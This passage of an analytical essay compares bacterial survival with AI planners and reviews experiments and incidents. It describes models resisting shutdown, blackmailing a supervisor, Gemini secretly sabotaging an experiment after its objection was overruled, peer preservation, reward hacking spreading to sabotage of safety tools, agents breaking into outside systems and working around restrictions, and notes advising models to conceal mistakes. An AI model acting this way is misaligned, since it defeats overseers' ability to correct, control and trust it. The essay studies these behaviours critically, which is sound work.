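Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv use a sugar-feeding bacterium as an illustration in a companion paper, *Empowerment*. More sugar lets it live longer, so it has more chances to move to different places and reproduce there. They don't calculate the empowerment of a real bacterium, but such a calculation might start from the grid. If sugar gave a cell enough energy to take five steps instead of two, it could reach 61 squares instead of 13, and its empowerment would rise from 3.7 to 5.9 bits.

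That calculation assumes the cell can sense its position, which *E. coli* can't do. If its sensors could register only whether the concentration was rising or falling, its empowerment could never exceed one bit, however far it could swim. Measurements of bacterial sensing don't give the cell's empowerment either, because empowerment depends on how much the cell's actions affect what it senses later. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) concerns how much information can pass from the surroundings to the cell.

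The original measure also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, while a bacterium reacts as it goes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version for people that lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Applying the measure to a swimming bacterium would require the same change.

Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a tendency to seek empowerment may have helped organisms survive and sped up evolution. If selection favoured this tendency, an organism would behave as though it were trying to have as much empowerment as possible, without having to know anything about it. Power-seeking would then be natural in bacteria as well as in planners.

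But selection favours leaving descendants, which isn't always the same as having options. Some bacteria respond to starvation by turning into spores, which can last for years but can't swim or feed. A spore has almost no empowerment over the next hour, though over a year it has more than a cell that starved. The bursting cell is a clearer exception, because it permanently loses all its options.

Maximising empowerment also differs from natural selection in preserving useless options. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness but can make a flash of light and see it. Maximising empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if neither helped the animal, while natural selection would tend to remove them if they used much energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule, which accounts for the energy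 an option uses but not for whether it leads to any descendants.

A machine can pursue empowerment directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. A controller could push the cart left or right, but it had no goal of keeping the pole up. At each step, it calculated how much empowerment it would have over the ten steps after each push, and chose the push that gave it more. This kept the pole balanced, because the controller could tip an upright pole either way but couldn't raise a fallen one.

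This controller is a planner, since it chooses by predicting, and power is its only final goal. It is also harmless, because its world contains only a cart and a pole. It balanced the pole much sooner than selection would have built a reflex to do so, but only because Klyubin and colleagues gave it an accurate model of how the pole moves.

### Where new methods come from

Bacteria acquire new ways of getting something through changes in their genes, either by mutation or by taking up genes from other bacteria. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, researchers started with *E. coli* that lacked some parts of the system for finding food, and evolution partly restored its function without any cell having to work out what was missing.

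A planner uses its model of the world to find new methods, so the coffee-fetching machine can work out that it needs a door pass before it reaches the door. Bacteria don't plan, so when they need a new trait to survive, some of them must already have it by chance.

Such accidents are more common than they sound because there are so many bacteria. If a useful mutation occurs once in a billion divisions, ten billion dividing cells produce about ten mutants in one generation. The mutation must then spread, which took about three days in the earlier example of bacteria escaping a poison. A planner may need only a few seconds to find a new method, and it can reject a thousand bad ones without any deaths.

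Planning is faster than selection, but a planner rejects methods by consulting its model, so any mistake in the model can end up in the plan. Selection tests variants in the real world, including the parts nobody understands. Bacteria can therefore become resistant to a drug without representing it, sometimes before chemists have worked out how the resistance works.

Bacteria and planners also differ in how far ahead they can look. *E. coli* compares conditions over the last few seconds and reacts to the change, so its behaviour depends entirely on the past. In quorum sensing, cells prepare for life in a squid as soon as their signal builds up, because crowding usually meant a squid for their ancestors. This can look like foresight, but they would do the same in a flask. A planner can prepare for something that has never happened, such as the first attempt to switch it off. How far ahead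 it can usefully look depends on how long its predictions stay accurate, and its goal determines whether it has any reason to look that far.

A bacterium's pursuit of resources also has no natural end. A single *E. coli* cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it and its descendants kept dividing every half hour, they would outweigh the Earth in under three days. They never do, because food runs out, waste builds up, and viruses and rival bacteria kill them. Individual responses do switch off, such as a cell's reaction to a constant level of sugar, but not because the cell has decided it has enough.

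A planner can stop because it has finished, as the coffee robot does once the coffee arrives. A planner with an unbounded goal may never finish, but it can still hold back if it predicts that taking more would ruin its supply. Bacteria have no such foresight, and a growing population can use up the food its descendants would have needed. Foresight also makes a planner harder to stop from outside. Bacteria can evolve ways around an obstacle after it has killed most of them, while a planner might see the obstacle coming and remove it first.

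### Whether every goal is really self-perpetuation

Freestone, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that self-perpetuation comes first in machines as well as in bacteria, and that any other goal appears only because it helps the system perpetuate itself. The comparison so far has instead treated survival as something that selection built into bacteria and that a planner might adopt as a means. Omohundro and Bostrom start with a final goal, such as managing somebody's schedule, and conclude that the system will try to keep itself running. Freestone agrees with their conclusion but thinks they have the order reversed. In Freestone's view, the squid's bacteria glow because glowing helped their ancestors copy their genes, and a machine that made paperclips would have to put its own survival first, because otherwise it wouldn't last long enough to make them.

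The principle behind this is that whatever fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, which Freestone accepts is a tautology. Antikythera publishes a similar argument that organisms come to treat being alive as good because those that didn't are no longer around. A tautology can still be informative when we apply it to something with a long history. A bacterium's ancestors have reproduced for billions of years, so we can be confident that it inherited habits that helped them do so. We can't infer the same about a newly built machine.

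Needing to survive long enough to achieve a goal also doesn't make survival the goal. A cruise missile, which *Survival* counts as purposive in a broad sense, has to stay in the air until it reaches its target, and then it destroys itself. The design persists because people keep building missiles that hit their targets, not because any missile tries to survive.

A defender of Freestone's view could reply that the design perpetuates itself rather than the individual system, just as the bursting cell's lineage does. The principle would then still hold, but it would no longer predict whether a particular AI system will resist being switched off. If companies build new models from those that cooperate, a model that lets people replace it may do more to perpetuate its design than one that resists.

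Freestone also doubts that AI systems can pursue any particular task until they are good at preserving themselves. But AI agents now carry out long tasks while people pay for their electricity, repair their hardware and decide when to retire them. The agents can do this because people keep them running, much as a worker bee can specialise in other work because the queen lays the eggs.

Freestone's own exceptions are the most troubling part of the argument. Predators sometimes eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can be so deadly that it dies out with its host. Similarly, an AI system might gain immense power, kill everyone, and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. It would have failed to perpetuate itself, but too late to protect people.

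## What experiments on AI models show

An AI model's behavior comes from its training, unlike that of a bacterium, which evolved. This section covers language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. Developers train them to imitate human writing, win human approval and finish tasks. None of this training directly rewards a model for staying switched on, but each kind could make it act as though it wanted to.

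Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of text by predicting the next word. Most of the people in that text want to live, and so do many of the fictional machines, so Shanahan and colleagues expect models, when prompted, to play characters that want to live.

Developers then train the model to give answers that people prefer. This should favour a model that does what its users ask, including when they ask it to stop. It can also favour answers that only look good, because people don't always notice mistakes.

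More recent models are also trained extensively, through reinforcement learning, on tasks such as fixing a computer program, where an automatic check scores each attempt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm.

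Grading a model only on results can train it to ignore restrictions. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and stopping at a restriction earns 0. A model that works around the restriction finishes the task, but one time in five the developers notice and deduct a point instead of awarding one. Working around the restriction earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so training reinforces it. For stopping to score better on average, the developers would have to notice more than half the time, or deduct more than 4 points whenever they did.

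Bad habits from such training may not stay within the tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development, and the model learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. Thorstad had asked why a small error in a system's goals should grow into a large one. This experiment gives one example of such growth, but doesn't show that it usually happens.

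### Why the length of tasks matters

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

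The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be 12 hours or 62.

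Longer tasks give a system more reason to seek power as a means, because it has more time to use whatever it gains. Suppose getting more computers takes two hours and halves the work that the task itself requires. A one-hour task would then take two and a half hours, so the computers wouldn't be worth getting, but a 27-hour task would take only fifteen and a half. The computers save time on any task longer than four hours, and models passed that length fairly recently. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

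A longer task also leaves more time for somebody to interrupt it. If the chance of interruption is 1% in each hour of work, it is about 24% for a 27-hour task. In Russell's coffee problem, the chance of interruption was exactly what the robot stood to gain by disabling the person.

A model that can finish a long software task may still be unable to plan a takeover. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gaining power over people probably depends more on this sort of judgement than on coding, and developers can't check that judgement automatically in training.

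### Four explanations

A model may resist being shut down, or take something nobody offered it, for several reasons. It may have reasoned that this would help it achieve its goal, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. It may have been imitating human stories, including stories about machines that fight to survive. It may have misunderstood unclear instructions. Or it may have kept going because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, without reasoning about what it would gain.

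These explanations predict different things when researchers change the goal, the wording of the prompt or the training.

| Explanation | Change the goal | Change the wording | Change the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a goal | Resistance stops when it no longer helps | Little effect, unless the new wording changes what the model is trying to do | Matters if it changes the model's goals or its ability to plan |
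| Imitating stories | Resistance may continue even when it is useless | A different role or setting changes the behaviour | Fewer stories about self-preserving machines, less resistance |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops when the instructions no longer conflict | Resistance stops once the priority is clear | Helps if it makes the model better at judging what people mean |
| Reward for finishing | Resistance stops when the task is done | A clear order to stop weakens the habit but may not end it | More reward for finishing at any price, more resistance |

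More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, rewarding a model for finishing tasks could give it the goal of finishing them, and it could then infer that being shut down would interfere.

### Tests of whether models allow shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran the best-known shutdown tests, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one when they were ready. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which Thorstad describes as the most capable models in the study, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

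Palisade then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

If GPT-5 had a strong, fixed drive to survive, adding one sentence to its instructions wouldn't remove it. Unclear instructions explain GPT-5's results well but Grok 4's less well, because an order to allow shutdown even at the expense of the task is fairly clear. Training that rewards finishing tasks explains Grok 4's results better, since a model rewarded only for finishing might need to be told more than once to leave a task unfinished.

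In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same behaviour, running each version of the test 1,000 times. The team used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if it immediately made the request that led to shutdown. Pausing to save its answers counted as a failure. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini complied 7% of the time without advance instructions about shutdown. This rose to 84% when the prompt warned that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must comply, and to 100% when the prompt made clear that complying mattered more than any other instruction.

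The team then tried to provoke a survival instinct by telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Gemini still complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. This counts against the idea that the models were playing the role of frightened machines, since the threat of being wiped should have made them more likely to play it.

In another version, the team restored the original instructions but requested shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Unclear instructions, reward for finishing and reasoning from a goal all predict this result, because the model had nothing left to finish. A general drive to survive doesn't predict it, since shutdown is just as final after the test as during it.

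In some of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33% of such runs without the advance warning and 89% of those with it. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle, because Gemini misread the shutdown message as part of it.

One reader of the Google DeepMind post disagreed that unclear instructions explained Gemini's behaviour. In the reader's view, Gemini had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that this was narrow instrumental reasoning tied to a particular task, and that the experiment gave no reason to believe in a more general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader answered that the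 theory had always been about reasoning tied to particular tasks.

The reader is right about the theory, since Russell's coffee robot also protects itself only to complete its task. But the researcher is right that the results show nothing beyond this, and a model that resists shutdown only to finish its maths problems is much easier to deal with than one that resists whatever it is doing. A researcher at Palisade has also agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general wish to survive.

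The remaining disagreement is about how much harmful behavior clear instructions can prevent. Developers can write an instruction about shutdown because they have thought of it, but the reader doubted that they could do the same for every harmful action that might help a system with its task. Even for shutdown, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind doesn't expect its wording to work in every setting. In its tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own.

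Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from these tests. Nothing harmful depended on whether a model shut down, all the models had the same kind of task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after Palisade added its instructions. These are good reasons for caution about catastrophes, but they matter less to the narrower question of whether models ever resist shutdown as the coffee robot would, because three models nearly always did before the instructions were added.

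### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment gave models a stronger reason to protect themselves and a much more harmful way to do it. In the best-known test, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

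*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account. Models from every major developer in the study showed at least some willingness to take harmful actions when they faced obstacles to their goals. Other tests involved corporate espionage and actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, and said it knew of no cases outside experiments.

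When Anthropic varied the situation, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflicting goal to protect. Telling models not to cause harm reduced such behaviour but did not end it, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation. Reward for finishing tasks is not a much better one, since a model with no threatened task had nothing to finish. Reasoning from a goal fits the models' written arguments, but when replacement was the only threat, that goal would have had to be something like survival.

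Such a goal might appear because the model is imitating text it was trained on. An email about an affair, found a few hours before a shutdown, is the kind of detail a novelist includes so that a character can use it later. Anthropic now favours a version of this explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The influence-function study of an earlier assistant also suggested imitation, though of a human rather than an AI.

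Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave like this. If so, training can remove the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the stories caused it, because a fix can work without reversing the original cause. A better test would be to train two models on the same text, except with stories about machines fighting for survival removed for one of them, and then give both the emails.

The test is now famous, so newer models may also recognise it. Researchers therefore need new situations to find out whether the underlying tendency has gone.

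### Secret sabotage by newer models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such situations. In one, a model works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to remove another AI model's internal representations of its own states. The agent has already objected in its messages that this would stop the other model from saying it withdraws its consent, and the project lead has replied that the decision is final.

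Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs. It told the team in eight of them, but in the other eleven it interfered secretly and presented the work as legitimate. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models interfered only openly, with totals ranging from two runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6.

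Unclear instructions can't explain the secret sabotage, because Gemini had read that the decision was final. A simple habit of finishing tasks can't explain it either, since Gemini made sure the experiment would fail. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would only lead the team to restart the experiment, so it would have to be subtle. This looks like a planner choosing means to an end, but the end was to protect another model's ability to object, not to ensure its own survival.

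Gemini may also have been imitating characters from stories. The prompt gave it two months of history on the project and described it as the team's unofficial technical lead. The prompt also included Gemini's ethical objection and its boss's decision to overrule it. A model continuing that story may well have the hero defy the boss. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same facts about the experiment without the record of its earlier objections. If it was acting on a concern of its own, it should still interfere.

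These results are better evidence that sabotage can happen than of how often it will. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. A model that never did so in 20 runs could still do it up to 16% of the time. In 12 of the runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the situation might be a test. Sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show that suspecting a test caused it.

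Another scenario by Lynch and colleagues makes it harder to attribute one steady aim to a model. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding this from investors. In one run it helped him hide the payment by leaving it out of a message to an investor and removing it from a spreadsheet, but it refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run it reported him to a lawyer and later warned investors, even though he had told it to stop. The model deferred too much to its user in the first run and overrode him in the second, whereas a model trying to gain control should have been more consistent.

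Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California also found models acting to keep other models from being shut down, a behavior they call peer preservation. The models did this more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. Reasoning from a goal explains this only if the other model was useful for achieving that goal. The researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, as people protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also suggested a more general aversion to harming other agents, which training on human approval could plausibly produce.

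### Hunger and reproduction in a simulation

Masumori and Ikegami's simulation is closer to the conditions in which bacteria evolved, because its agents, which are run by language models, need energy to stay alive. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a patch of food supplies 50. An agent with at least 150 units can use them to produce another agent.

In one experiment with plenty of food, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the agents could only move in one of four directions, stay put or reproduce. An agent that chose randomly among these six actions would try to reproduce once every six steps on average. Some agents built up much more than 150 units before reproducing, but random choice would also produce delays. The growth therefore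 shows only that the agents found enough food and sometimes chose to reproduce when it was one of six options.

Comparing the models is more informative. When two agents were starving side by side, the one run by Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials and never attacked, although this left it with less time to live. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 also never attacked. If all language models had absorbed the same survival instinct from human writing, they should have behaved more alike. Human writing contains generosity as well as fear, and later training may affect which one a model imitates.

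Describing the situation as a game also affected the models differently. It greatly reduced attacks by GPT-4o and reduced them from 50% to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left them at 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing "kill" with "eliminate" made little difference to any of the models in preliminary tests. Each condition apparently had only six trials, so even the change in GPT-4o would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

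The agents also behaved differently once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. In a world with two rich patches of food and a limit on population, those run by GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed put, while those run by GPT-4o kept exploring. Neither group seized control of the food supply. The GPT-4.1-mini agents are a counterexample to the idea that any agent able to gather resources will keep gathering them.

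### Power or persistence

Experiments can mislead because researchers design them to provoke particular behaviour. Real incidents don't have this problem, though it is harder to tell what caused them.

The most serious incidents Anthropic has reported occurred during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems after being told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Because the models were assigned to break into systems and had false information about where they were, these cases are weak evidence that Claude sought access for its own purposes.

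The cases Anthropic reported in October 2026 are more informative because they arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a form they shouldn't have or accessed data meant to be off limits. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said their effects were minimal. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, meaning that a model couldn't finish the task within the rules and worked around them instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer tasks might have prevented some cases, but noted that people give models unclear tasks every day.

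Unclear instructions and rewards for finishing tasks both fit these cases well. Reasoning from a goal also fits, since access to the data helped with the task. Imitation of stories fits poorly, because few stories are about machines determined to finish routine tasks.

OpenAI had disclosed similar behaviour in September. Its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In another case, they used an internal software store to exchange progress reports and requests for help. Later that month, the company said that agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had seen private information or changed anything at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with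 US government websites*).

The message board was a resource in Omohundro and Bostrom's sense, because it let the agents do things together that they couldn't do alone, but they seem to have wanted it for their current tasks. One agent read that others had found the same problem impossible and concluded that its own answer would probably be incomplete too. An agent gathering power for later would have had more reason to keep the message board than to report that it was stuck.

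Some of the notes OpenAI found are harder to explain as persistence. While training a version of its Astra model, OpenAI found 27 cases in which the model left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. In one, the model wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient". This didn't help with any task that Forlini mentions. The note resembles the prompts people post online to make chatbots drop their rules, so imitation is the most likely explanation. But if a model later reads such a note and acts on it, the source of the wording matters little. Notes by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, advised concealing mistakes. Reward for finishing tasks explains these notes more easily, because a mistake that nobody notices doesn't lower the score.

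The incident that came closest to seeking power over a person was small. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed. The agent was still pursuing its task, but a person was now the obstacle, so it tried to control what he did.

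A planner that seeks power as a means is persisting at a task, so persistence and power-seeking are not really alternatives. Such a planner will try to control people whenever they are in the way and nothing in its goals or training stops it. A more general pursuit of power would involve taking things that the current task doesn't need, or keeping them after the task ends. None of the four categories in Anthropic's October report involves this.

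Anthropic made a similar distinction in April 2026, when it assessed the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The company didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals, but had seen that it was willing to misbehave to complete tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's tests, reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Even at that low rate, a model that gives ten million responses a day could do this up to a thousand times a day.
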